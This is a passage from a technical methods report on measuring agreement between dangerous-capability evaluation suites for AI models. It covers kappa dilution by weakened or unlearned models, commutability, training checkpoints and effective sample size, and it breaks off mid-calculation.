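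Scoring methods can also produce agreement. Desai and colleagues predicted the correlation between two tests from whether the tests shared a concept and whether they shared a format. Format had twice the weight of concept (0.275 against 0.138). The main division was between tests that use a language model as the judge and tests that don't. Two capability suites with the same kind of judge might therefore agree more than their content warrants.

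Shanghai AI Lab also ran general tests on the same eighteen models, which allows a direct check on the cyber results. GAIA tests everyday assistant tasks that require tools such as a web browser. Its six highest-scoring models are also the top six on PACEBench, so the two tests have a kappa of 1. MMLU-Pro tests academic knowledge and reasoning. Five of its top six models are also in PACEBench's top six, which gives a kappa of 0.75. GAIA, which has no special focus on hacking, therefore matched PACEBench as well as the best of the four cybersecurity tests did, and MMLU-Pro matched it better than two of them did.

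Whether this matters depends on how the suites are used. A developer who only wants to predict an expensive suite's result from a cheaper one can use agreement that comes from general capability, as long as the next model's cyber skills keep pace with its other skills. The prediction could fail for a model trained specially for cyber work or trained without hazardous biology data. A regulator who wants to use one suite to confirm another's result about a specific danger needs the two to agree more closely with each other than either does with a general test. Running a general test on the same models costs little, and on the eighteen models here it would have shown that the perfect kappa between OpsEval and PACEBench was not specific to cybersecurity.

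## Deliberately weakened models as extra comparison cases

All thirteen models in Reflection's biology comparison were above both human references, so kappa was undefined. A few "below" verdicts would have made it defined. An evaluator who can't find models that fall below the references could make some by deliberately weakening a capable model. Developers already weaken models for safety reasons, so the techniques exist, and one capable model could yield dozens of extra cases.

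Counting weakened models alongside ordinary ones requires three assumptions. The weakened models must score near the thresholds, where two suites could plausibly disagree. Weakening must lower scores on both suites in the way that an ordinary lack of capability would. A weakened model's results must not simply duplicate those of the model it was made from. How well these assumptions hold depends on the method of weakening.

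### Four ways to weaken a model

The simplest method is to use a smaller model from the same family. Developers often release a model in several sizes. For example, Dementaviciute and colleagues tested the 12-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma-3. A smaller model is usually worse at nearly everything, so it tends to score lower on tests of both dangerous and harmless capabilities. The evaluator can't choose how much lower, because only the sizes the developer trained are available.

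Another method leaves the model unchanged but cuts its tools or computing budget, for instance by removing its web browser, shortening its answers or allowing fewer attempts. The number of attempts matters most when one success is enough for an "above" verdict. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 finished the attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 20%, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but only a 20% chance in one. Cutting the number of attempts to one would not change its score on a suite that already allows only one attempt per question.

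A smaller budget can also change how the models rank. In Mislead Debate, the persuasion test that Dementaviciute and colleagues set aside as unreliable, a model argues for a wrong answer against two other agents. The researchers had limited each message to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), a tighter limit than in the original test. Without the limit, reliability rose from 0.74 to 0.93, and the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.21 with the old one.

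Filtering removes hazardous text from the data before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with the same design and amount of training but different filters. The stricter filter used a list of biological terms and removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, which uses harmless questions as a proxy for weapons-relevant knowledge. Filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one on multiple-choice questions. They scored at chance on cloze questions, in which the options are not shown together and the tester checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. The researchers saw no overall decline on tests unrelated to biology.

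The filter used less than 1% of the training compute. But making a filtered version of a frontier model would require training the whole model again, which few people could afford just to add a test case.

Unlearning takes less compute because it starts from a finished model. The developer adjusts the model, or changes its internal calculations while it runs, so that it does badly on a chosen subject. Researchers commonly measure the result with WMDP, which has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026). To check whether the model has also become worse at other subjects, they use MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions on 57 academic and professional subjects.

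Some methods are very selective. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that its intervention cut the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 43.1% to 26.5% on the cyber questions. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the model lost about 92% of its advantage over guessing. The model's accuracy on MMLU fell by less than one point.

Other methods damage the model more widely. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares several on Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5B. Two aggressive methods brought WMDP accuracy close to chance but also cut MMLU accuracy substantially, while the paper's own method preserved much more of it. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) also reports near-chance accuracy on hazardous questions, with less harm to MMLU accuracy than aggressive methods cause. The experiments in *Latent Instruction Representation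 Alignment* (2026) stopped any run once the model's errors on harmless text passed a limit, beyond which it tended to write nonsense or repeat single words dozens of times. Unlearning can therefore remove knowledge of one subject or damage the model in general, and these two outcomes have opposite effects on a comparison of suites.

### Dilution by models far below the thresholds

Most of the models in these studies would be far below a danger threshold even before weakening. The largest in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* has 34 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until they reached 50% on WMDP-Bio. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the same questions, so even the unfiltered parent model did little better than a rule that uses no biology. By comparison, o1 scored about 87% on all of WMDP.

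Adding such weak models can make two suites appear to agree well when they don't. Suppose an evaluator has run two suites on six frontier models. Both suites place two models above and two below, and each suite alone places one further model above. They agree on four of six models, or 67%. Each suite places half the models above, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.33. The evaluator then adds weakened models that both suites place below:

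| Weakened models added | Both above | First only | Second only | Neither | Percent agreement | Kappa | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 67% | 0.33 | 67% |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 89% | 0.60 | 67% |
| 24 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 26 | 93% | 0.63 | 67% |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 102 | 98% | 0.66 | 67% |

With twelve weakened models added, agreement is 89% and kappa is 0.60, but the suites still disagree about the same two frontier models. The exact interval for percent agreement narrows from 22–96% to 65–99%. The interval for positive agreement stays at 13–97% because the extra models add no "above" verdicts.

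Kappa can also be written directly in terms of the four counts:

κ = 2(*ad* − *bc*) / [(*a* + *b*)(*b* + *d*) + (*a* + *c*)(*c* + *d*)]

The weakened models increase only *d*. When *d* is very large, the terms without it hardly matter, and the formula becomes 2*ad* / [(2*a* + *b* + *c*)*d*], which simplifies to 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*), or positive agreement. In this example, kappa therefore rises towards 0.67 but cannot exceed it.

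Twelve older models had the same effect on the running example. The supply of older models is limited, but an evaluator can keep making weakened ones until kappa is as close to positive agreement as they like.

An evaluator could try to avoid this by weakening a frontier model only slightly, so that it is near a threshold. But the two suites have different thresholds, and a model adjusted to be at one may be far from the other. If the model is at both, each verdict depends on noise and the suites agree about half the time, however well they agree on released models. The measured agreement therefore depends largely on how much the evaluator chooses to weaken the model.

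### Clear-cut cases in medicine

Medical researchers have long had the same problem with diagnostic tests. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the first description of it to David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein, who observed in 1978 that a study can misrepresent how well a test works if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. Tests make most of their errors on people close to the cut-off, so a study with few such people finds few errors. For example, a pregnancy test would look better in an antenatal clinic, where nearly everyone is either clearly pregnant or very unlikely to be, than in the wider community, where some women are in the first weeks of pregnancy.

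Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a test in two populations, each with a disease prevalence of 20%. When many people were near the cut-off, the test detected 85% of those with the disease and cleared 95% of those without it. When most people were far from the cut-off, the figures were 98% and 99%.

Suppose two capability suites have the error rates of this simulated test, their errors are independent, and 20% of the models are dangerous. If many models are near the threshold, the suites agree on 87% of models and kappa is 0.62. If most models are clear-cut, the suites agree on 98% and kappa is 0.93. The share of dangerous models is the same in both cases, unlike in the dilution example, so the rise in kappa comes entirely from replacing borderline models with clear-cut ones.

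Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, examined how study design affected measured accuracy in 184 published studies of 218 medical tests. They measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. This ratio was three times as high (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5) in studies that recruited patients and healthy controls separately. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006) reports that it was 4.9 times as high in studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, but the interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3, so this estimate is weak evidence on its own.

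These studies compare tests with a known diagnosis, while two capability suites can only be compared with each other, but the inflation has the same cause. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes separately recruited controls as the "healthiest of the healthy", and the nearest equivalent for a capability suite is a model with no hazardous knowledge left.

### Weakening that affects only one suite

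Selective weakening can cause the opposite error. Suppose the first suite tests recall from memory, and the second tests practical tasks with reference documents supplied. The evaluator makes unlearned versions of the two frontier models that were above on both suites, removing their hazardous knowledge. These versions are below on the first suite but still above on the second. Adding them to the original six models gives counts of 2, 1, 3 and 2. Agreement falls from 67% to 50% and kappa from 0.33 to 0.06. If the evaluator makes a second unlearned version of each parent and gets the same verdicts, kappa falls to −0.03.

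The same six frontier models can therefore yield a kappa of 0.60 or −0.03, depending on how the evaluator made the extra cases. Neither figure measures how often the suites disagree about models intended for release.

O'Brien and colleagues found a case of this kind. They wrote a 1,000-question biology test with the help of a language model and ran it with and without a passage containing the answer. Filtered models, like the unfiltered model, performed well when they had the passage. Filtering removes what a model remembers but leaves its ability to use a document, so a filtered model could easily be below the threshold on a closed-book suite and above it on an open-book one. A small model without the knowledge might fail the open-book suite too, because it also reads and reasons less well.

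Question format can have a similar effect. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit-breaking, an unlearning-type method that disrupts how a model processes hazardous text internally. On WMDP-Bio questions, circuit-breaking gave slightly lower scores in multiple-choice format, while filtering gave slightly lower scores in cloze format. If the threshold for each format lay between the two models' scores, each model would be above the threshold on one format and below it on the other.

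Some attempts to weaken models raise their scores. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on documents full of false biology. This often improved the filtered models' results, perhaps because the documents made them familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the questions.

Unlearning may also remove harmless knowledge that a naturally weak model would keep. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, people reviewed 128 of the WMDP cyber questions and judged that 20 didn't test anything dangerous, such as one about which command compresses files. A model that had lost only the dangerous knowledge would still do as well as before on those 20. The paper's model, Gemma 2 9B, started at 58%, so its score after ideal unlearning would be about 30%:

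(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 ≈ 0.30

The same calculation for Zephyr-7B, which started at 43.1%, gives about 28%. The model scored 26.5% after the intervention, so it may have lost some harmless knowledge as well, though a gap this small could be chance. O'Brien and colleagues also found that lost abilities return more easily after circuit-breaking than after filtering, which is some evidence that unlearning hides knowledge more than it removes it.

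### Commutability

Weakened models would need a property that laboratory medicine calls commutability. An artificial sample is commutable if the results two measuring methods give for it are related in the same way as their results for natural samples. A 2020 podcast from the journal Clinical Chemistry credits the term to New York State Department of Health staff, who introduced it in the journal in January 1973.

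Laboratories calibrate and check their equipment with artificial samples, which have to be uniform and keep for a long time. *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification* (Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez, 2025) examines three such materials for measuring metals in blood. To make them, the producers broke open the blood cells, removed the debris, added calcium and metals, and freeze-dried the result. Two methods that give matching results on fresh blood might not do so on this processed blood. If they don't, the material is non-commutable, and calibrating with it can make the methods agree less well on patients' samples than before.

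*IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 1* (Miller, Schimmel and colleagues, 2018) describes how to test for commutability. The laboratory measures the artificial material and a set of representative patient samples with both methods, then checks whether the material fits the pattern of the patient samples. An older way to check this is to draw a regression line through the patients' results and calculate a 95% prediction interval, a band that should contain 95% of further patients' results. The material passes if its results fall inside the band. Linsinger and colleagues object that if the patients' results are scattered widely enough, practically any material will pass.

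The newer approach compares the average difference between the two methods on patient samples with their difference on the artificial material. Before the test, the laboratory sets the largest acceptable gap between these two differences, based on what would affect a medical decision. The material is commutable if the gap and its whole margin of error are within that limit, and non-commutable if they are entirely outside it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Most of Linsinger and colleagues' results were inconclusive, even with 42 patient blood samples.

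For capability suites, the unaltered frontier models take the place of the patient samples. An evaluator would run both suites on those models, plot one score against the other, and check whether the weakened models follow the same pattern. This test needs many unaltered frontier models, and few are available. Linsinger and colleagues follow a recommendation of at least 30 patient samples. *Experiences and challenges for EQA providers in assessing the commutability of control*, a paper on quality checks for laboratories, gives the same number but describes the full procedure as virtually impossible for the organisations that run such checks.

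With only eight unaltered models, few weakened models would fail the test. Suppose the unaltered models' scores on the second suite scatter around the regression line with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a weakened model scores two standard deviations below their average on the first suite. The prediction interval for its second score would extend about 32 points either side of the line, compared with 22 points if there were thirty unaltered models. On a suite scored from 0 to 100, most weakened models would fall within a band 64 points wide, including many that respond to the two suites quite differently from an unaltered model.

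An evaluator with 30 unaltered models would have little need for weakened ones, since 28 can be enough to tell a poor pair of suites from a good one.

The unaltered models' scores also have to cover the range where the weakened models score. Linsinger and colleagues could not evaluate one of their materials for chromium because it contained less than any of the patient samples. Likewise, comparison with frontier models can't establish whether a weakened model that scores below all of them is commutable. Filling the gap with other weakened models would assume that those models are commutable, which is what the test is meant to establish. Linsinger and colleagues added metals to 22 of their 42 patient samples to cover the full range, but Miller and colleagues caution that any modification of a patient sample may affect commutability and needs its own preliminary check.

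One possible solution is to test a weakening method on small open models, which are plentiful, and assume that it works the same way on frontier models. Similarly, Miller and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect that if some pools of patient samples prove commutable, others prepared in the same way will too. Extending results from small models to frontier ones is a bigger step, however, and the persuasion tests that agreed modestly on smaller models showed no agreement on frontier ones. Unaltered materials can also fail a commutability test. *Exploring the standardization of human nasal antibody measurements* compares several materials with 30 nasal swabs, and the more concentrated samples of blood serum failed. Serum is also a natural sample, but it is a different kind from the one the methods were meant to measure.

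Smaller models from the same family are probably the closest to commutable, because they lack capability for ordinary reasons. They are also the most likely to fall far below both thresholds. A selectively unlearned frontier model can remain near a threshold, but ordinary training would rarely produce its pattern of abilities.

### Results that repeat the parent's

A weakened model also shares much of its behaviour with its parent. Since Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU hardly changed, a suite that doesn't depend on the removed knowledge would probably classify the unlearned version the same way as the original. This happened in the earlier invented example, where the second suite placed each unlearned model above because it had placed the parent above. Removing a model's web browser is an even clearer case, because its score on a suite that never uses the browser is the same as the parent's.

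O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models share less with the unfiltered one, since each was trained from scratch, but they still have the same design and most of the same training data. Ten weakened versions of one parent therefore provide much less information than ten separate models.

### Uses and reporting

Weakened models are more useful for finding out what a suite responds to than for estimating how often two suites agree. If even one unlearned model scores clearly below the threshold on one suite and above it on the other, the two suites can't be measuring exactly the same thing. This difference may never show up in ordinary models, because their knowledge and practical skill tend to improve together.

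Weakened models can also help show whether two suites agree only because both measure general capability, which made a test of everyday assistant tasks match PACEBench perfectly. If a model loses its hazardous biology knowledge but keeps its MMLU score, any fall in its score on a biology suite is due to the missing knowledge. If its scores fall on two suites, both measure something specific to the danger. If only one score falls, the suites' earlier agreement probably came from general capability or from skills that the weakening left intact. The close relation between the original model and its weakened version is an advantage here, because little else differs between them.

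Agreement statistics should come from unaltered models alone, with the weakened models in a separate list. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a reporting standard for diagnostic studies that asks researchers to describe how severe the disease was among their participants, so that readers can judge how clear-cut the cases were. For weakened models, the equivalent is to name the parent, the method and the change on a general test, and to give the verdicts before and after. An evaluator who weakened three of the models in the running example might report:

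| Weakened model | Parent's verdicts (first suite, second suite) | New verdicts | Change on a general test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 after unlearning | above, above | below, above | −1 point |
| Model 2 with one attempt per task instead of ten | above, above | above, below | none |
| Smaller version of model 3 | above, above | below, below | −20 points |

These invented results suggest that the first suite depends on remembered knowledge and the second on repeated attempts. The smaller version of model 3 is the least informative, since a model that is worse at everything would fail both suites in almost any pair. If the evaluator had added the three models to the original eight, agreement would have dropped from 87.5% to 73% and kappa from 0.75 to 0.44, and a reader could not have told that two of the three disagreements came from the evaluator's own changes.

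## Intermediate training checkpoints as extra comparison cases

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training. A checkpoint is usually less capable than the finished model because it has had less training, which is a more ordinary kind of weakness than unlearning or a missing web browser. New releases often skip much of the range around the two thresholds, as they did on CyScenarioBench. A run that ends above both thresholds must have passed through that range, so its checkpoints could supply the missing cases. But the checkpoints of one run are all versions of one model, so they add less evidence than the same number of separate models would.

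### Which checkpoints exist and who can test them

Pretraining checkpoints come from the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. At this stage it is a base model, which continues whatever passage it receives and has not been trained to hold a conversation. Post-training checkpoints come from the next stage, in which the developer teaches the model to follow instructions and often uses reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks. Pre-release checkpoints are late versions of the model that a developer shares with outside testers before launch.

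Small open models have plenty of public checkpoints. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) counts 154 for each model in the Pythia series, one every 1,000 training steps after a denser early set. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) used the last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2 at four sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. Most of these models are probably so far below any danger threshold that adding them would dilute a comparison, as adding weakened models does.

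Only the developer can test checkpoints from throughout a frontier training run. Outside evaluators get the one or two late checkpoints the developer chooses to share, sometimes for a week or less.

### Why early checkpoints struggle with agentic tasks

Many capability suites are agentic: the model has to act over many steps, such as by typing commands into a simulated network. The scaffold, the software that connects the model to the task, relies on the model to follow a system prompt and write its commands in a fixed format. Base models have not learned to do this, and the scaffold often cannot parse their output. Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) considered it infeasible to run base models through such tasks from start to finish, so in *APTBench* they converted the tasks into multiple-choice and text-completion questions.

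Some of the same researchers later found a way to run the actual tasks. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, present each task as a document for the model to continue. The document opens with the first few steps of another model's attempt, and the scaffold gives a short hint if the model repeats itself or submits its work without changing anything. With one scaffold, six open base models solved 7% to 38% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt.

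These scores are not directly comparable with those of finished models, because the opening steps come from a model that has already had post-training. They also depend on the scaffold. Qwen3.5-9B solved 22% of the bugs with one scaffold and 33% with another, so it would exceed a 25% threshold only with the second.

An early checkpoint may score below the threshold on an agentic suite only because it could not handle the format. If the other suite uses questions and answers, the model may cross that suite's threshold much earlier for reasons unrelated to the danger.

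Another option is to give every checkpoint the same short post-training before testing it. This takes more work and changes the model under test, and the evidence conflicts on whether it preserves the order of the models. Qin, Huang and colleagues found that the order from their agentic tests held after the models received the same light fine-tuning. *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports a severe mismatch between rankings before and after fine-tuning, possibly because its rankings came from conventional benchmarks. The choice of post-training data also matters, since *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) reports that one base model performed very differently after training on different datasets. For agentic suites, checkpoints from the developer's own post-training are safer, because they can already use the format and are closer to what the developer will release.

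### Two cases of pre-release testing

UK AISI has tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on two simulated networks, a corporate one called The Last Ones and an industrial one called Cooling Tower. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the first checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of its 32 steps on average. It never finished Cooling Tower, where it got stuck in the sections that involve ordinary IT systems. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. If one complete attack counts as "above", the results on the two networks disagree for the first checkpoint and agree for the second, although both checkpoints have the same product name.

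Chance could explain part of this. Suppose both checkpoints had a 15% chance of finishing Cooling Tower on any attempt. Ten attempts would then all fail 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰), so the first checkpoint could have been "below" through bad luck. The results on The Last Ones are also compatible with equal ability. With nine successes in twenty attempts between them, two equally able checkpoints would differ by at least three successes about 37% of the time.

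Evidence from other tests makes it more likely that the improvement is real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. It finds that the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners in April is much stronger than an "early" version from an internal checkpoint.

According to Epoch AI's sources, Mythos Preview's result on Microsoft's CTI-REALM, a test of cyber defence, comes from the early version, while its result on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on a browser engine, comes from the April version. An evaluator who built a two-by-two table from published scores could easily mistake these for results from one model.

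From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5, which could have provided another pair to compare, but it ran its scored tests only on the later one. Three experts had about 22 hours of conversation with the two checkpoints, which produced qualitative findings but no verdicts. The exercise therefore adds one model to a comparison of suites and cannot show whether the suites would have sorted the two checkpoints the same way.

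Refusals also remained a problem with early access. The external filters that block biological content were off, but the checkpoint still refused all or part of 23% of the Screening Evasion samples in ABC-Bench. It also refused often on most tasks in ABLE, a protein design suite. Sometimes it announced a refusal and then gave a partly correct answer, so on several ABLE tasks its raw accuracy was higher than the share of attempts it did not refuse.

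### The effective number of models

Two checkpoints from one run share a design, training data and most of their training history. If two suites disagree about one checkpoint, they will probably disagree about the other. Released models from the same family, such as two sizes or two successive versions, share less, but the same reasoning applies. The effective number of models is the number of independent models that would provide as much information as the related ones.

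To calculate it, give each model a 1 if the suites disagree about it and a 0 if they agree. The average of these numbers is the disagreement rate. Let σ² be the variance of each number and *r* the correlation between two members of one family, with no correlation between families. The total for a family of *m* members has *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each equal to *r*σ², so its variance is

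*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)*r*σ² = *m*σ²[1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

There are *n*/*m* families among *n* models. Adding up their variances and dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the disagreement rate:

(σ²/*n*)[1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

With *n*\* independent models, the variance would be σ²/*n*\*. The two are equal when

*n*\* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Fifteen checkpoints from three training runs have *m* = 5. At *r* = 0.8 they count as 15/4.2, or about 3.6 models, and at *r* = 0.3 as 15/2.2, or about 6.8. Testing ten times as many checkpoints from the same runs hardly helps when the correlation is high:

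| Correlation within a run | 15 checkpoints from 3 runs | 150 checkpoints from 3 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 150 |
| 0.3 | 6.8 | 9.6 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |

As the number of checkpoints per run grows, the effective number of models approaches the number of runs divided by *r*. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) evaluated between 61 and 94 checkpoints from each of six open models, 467 in all. If *r* were 0.5, those 467 checkpoints would count as about twelve models.

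Families of released models usually differ in size, so the formula becomes *n*² / (*n* + *r*Σ*m*(*m* − 1)), summing over families of size *m*. Shanghai AI Lab's eighteen models include six Qwen and four Llama models. If the other eight are unrelated and *r* is 0.5, the eighteen count as 324/39, or 8.3, independent models. PACEBench and CyberMetric agreed on 16 of the eighteen. The Wilson interval for that rate is 67% to 97% with eighteen independent models and 55% to 98% with 8.3.

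Anglin studied texts nested within authors, much as checkpoints are nested within training runs, and found that accurate intervals need the right degrees of freedom as well as the effective number. The degrees of freedom reflect how many independent groups the estimate of spread is based on. With three runs there are only two degrees of freedom, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of 1.96.

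Resampling by family doesn't require knowing *r*. A cluster bootstrap draws whole families at random and keeps all their members, as Desai and colleagues did. A hierarchical bootstrap draws families and then members within each one. In Anglin's simulations, the hierarchical version was more accurate when each author had written a moderate number of texts, but its intervals were too wide when each had written only a few. Long series of checkpoints are like the first case, and pairs of released siblings are like the second. Both methods need a reasonable number of families.

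### Why three runs cannot establish the correlation

An evaluator could try to estimate *r* from the data by comparing how much disagreement varies between runs and within them. The usual estimate is

*r* = (*B* − *W*) / (*B* + (*m* − 1)*W*)

where *B* is *m* times the variance of the runs' disagreement rates and *W* is the average variance within a run. Suppose the suites disagree about three of the fifteen checkpoints. If all three come from one run, *B* is 0.6, *W* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.5. If each run supplies one, *B* is 0, *W* is 0.2 and *r* is −0.25. The estimate therefore depends heavily on where a few disagreements happen to fall, and with no disagreements it is 0/0.

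Even the clearer result is very uncertain. The standard 95% interval for a correlation of 0.5 from three families of five checkpoints is 0.03 to 0.98, which would make the fifteen checkpoints equivalent to anywhere from 3 to 13 independent models. That interval assumes normally distributed data, so it is only a rough guide for yes-or-no disagreements. Testing more checkpoints from the same runs would measure *W* better, but *B* would still be estimated from three disagreement rates.

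An evaluator could borrow a value of *r* from other models, but there appears to be no published estimate for capability suites. The cautious choice is to assume *r* is 1 and count each run once. The formula also treats members of a family as interchangeable, but checkpoints are ordered.

### What one training run contributes

If a model's capability rises steadily through a training run, it crosses each suite's threshold once and stays above it. If it crosses the first suite's threshold at 60% of training and the second's at 70%, the suites agree on every checkpoint before 60% and after 70%, and disagree on every one between. The run has one crossing gap of ten percentage points, and testing more checkpoints can only locate the ends of that gap more precisely.

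Percent agreement depends on which part of the run the evaluator samples. With many evenly spaced checkpoints, the results would be:

| Part of the run sampled | Share of checkpoints in the gap | Percent agreement | Kappa | Crossing gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10/100 | 90% | 0.78 | 10 points |
| Second half | 10/50 | 80% | 0.55 | 10 points |
| 55% to 75% | 10/20 | 50% | 0.20 | 10 points |

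The suites and the model are the same in every row, so an evaluator could report nearly any level of agreement by choosing the first and last checkpoints. Including checkpoints from the beginning of training raises agreement in the same way as adding old or weakened models.

Eight checkpoints from this one run could have produced the running example. If they were saved at every 12.5% of training, the first four would be below both thresholds, the fifth above only one, and the last three above both. These are the counts in the original table, so percent agreement is again 87.5% and kappa is 0.75. But the exact interval of 47% to 99.7% assumes eight independent models, and these checkpoints all come from one run.

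If the evaluator saved twice as many checkpoints, two of sixteen would fall in the gap. Agreement would still be 87.5%, and the exact interval would narrow to 62–98%, but the evaluator would learn nothing more about how the suites behave on any other model.

Eight checkpoints also give only a rough estimate of the gap. The first crossing must lie between 50% and 62.5% of training and the second between 62.5% and 75%, so the gap could be anything from just above zero to 25 percentage points. An evaluator can narrow this range by testing more checkpoints near each crossing. With 100 saved copies, the evaluator can find a single crossing in about seven tests per suite by halving the remaining range each time. An outsider with two copies cannot do this search. In the Mythos Preview case, the model crossed The Last Ones at or before the first checkpoint and Cooling Tower somewhere between the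 two. This shows the order of the crossings, unless the result was due to chance, but not the size of the gap.

A developer who replaced the first suite with the second would get the warning ten points of training later. If the second suite is late by a similar amount in every run, lowering its threshold would make both suites give their warnings at about the same point. A gap that varies widely or changes direction from run to run suggests that the suites respond to different abilities.

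### Whether capability rises steadily

The analysis assumes one crossing per suite, but in practice scores fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues measured this as the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last 30 checkpoints, divided by its average score. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it was 1.2% on MMLU, 2.4% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 3.7% on HumanEval (a coding test). For the smallest OLMo 2, it was much higher on GSM8K (15.3%) and HumanEval (12.4%).

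Larger models are not necessarily steadier. Dividing fluctuations by the average score makes a weak model's fluctuations look larger. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, measured the average change in score between checkpoints without this division in seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, and found no consistent relationship with size. In the last fifth of the largest model's training, its scores on exam questions averaged 54.7% with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Answers to many individual questions kept switching between right and wrong even late in training.

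Wang, Tian and colleagues tested for a steady rise more directly. Within one run, they calculated Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, between the order of the checkpoints and their scores. τ is 1 if every checkpoint scores higher than all earlier ones, and about 0 if the scores move at random. Ignoring ties, the later checkpoint scores higher in (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs. Across fourteen benchmarks, τ ranged from 0.04 to 0.71, so the later checkpoint scored higher in between 52% and 85% of pairs. On HumanEval, the figure was 72%. Some of these curves rise fairly steadily over a long stretch, but a steady rise is a poor description of any few neighbouring checkpoints.

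Fluctuations of this size would produce several false crossings. Suppose the underlying score rises by half a point per checkpoint and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of two points. The verdict would then change between four and five times on average, instead of once. A binary search could settle on any of these changes. A two-by-two table of such checkpoints would also count some disagreements caused by noise within one suite rather than a lasting difference between the suites.

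Comparing two methods at a single checkpoint can even give the wrong ranking. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used a grammar test to compare two ways of training a small model. The new method was ahead by 2.93 points at one checkpoint, but over six checkpoints it was behind by 0.28 points on average and led at only two.

Scores also fluctuate during post-training. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports scores from 14 to 19 on a 19-item test for checkpoints from two reinforcement-learning runs. The checkpoint shipped from each run had that run's highest score. A released model's score may therefore be partly luck, at least on the test its developer used to choose it. The model could look less capable on a second suite that played no part in the choice, simply because it would not benefit from all of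 the same luck there.

Smoothing the curve largely solves the problem of noise. One method is to average the weights of neighbouring checkpoints, which gives a merged model whose scores fluctuate less. Wang, Tian and colleagues found that merging four checkpoints raised τ on thirteen of their fourteen benchmarks. Evaluators who would rather not test a merged model can average the checkpoints' scores instead. In the example with two-point errors, averaging the scores of twenty checkpoints around the threshold reduces the standard error to 0.45 points, which is small enough to locate the crossing to within about one checkpoint.

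Smoothing does not help with sudden jumps. Qin, Huang and colleagues ran nine checkpoints of one model through SWE-bench Verified. The success rate went from 10% at the end of the second training stage to 27% at the end of the third, then only to 31% by the end of the fifth. The third stage introduced records of agents at work as well as longer documents, so either could have caused the jump. If two suites had thresholds in that range, the model would cross them close together in training because it learned quickly there, even if one threshold was much more demanding. The model's score on a general test is therefore worth recording at each crossing, along with the share of training completed.

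### One gap per run

The main argument for using checkpoints is that some are close to both thresholds, where the suites are most likely to disagree. These checkpoints come from ordinary training, so they are more likely to be commutable with released models than copies that have had a subject removed. This argument is strongest for late post-training checkpoints. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining is still a different kind of model from a released one, and it should first be tested on question-and-answer suites.

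The evaluator should reduce the checkpoints from each run to a single crossing gap and use these gaps as the data. To calculate a gap, the evaluator fixes both thresholds and the rule for refusals in advance, smooths each suite's curve, and subtracts the first suite's crossing point from the second's, keeping the sign. Post-training runs from the same base model belong to one family, so the evaluator should average their gaps and count the average once. If a run ends before the model reaches one of the thresholds, only the minimum size of its gap is known. Leaving out such runs would make the average too small, because the longest gaps are the most likely to be cut off.

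Suppose three runs have gaps of 4, 10 and 16 points. The average is 10 and the standard deviation is 6, so the 95% interval is

10 ± 4.30 × 6/√3

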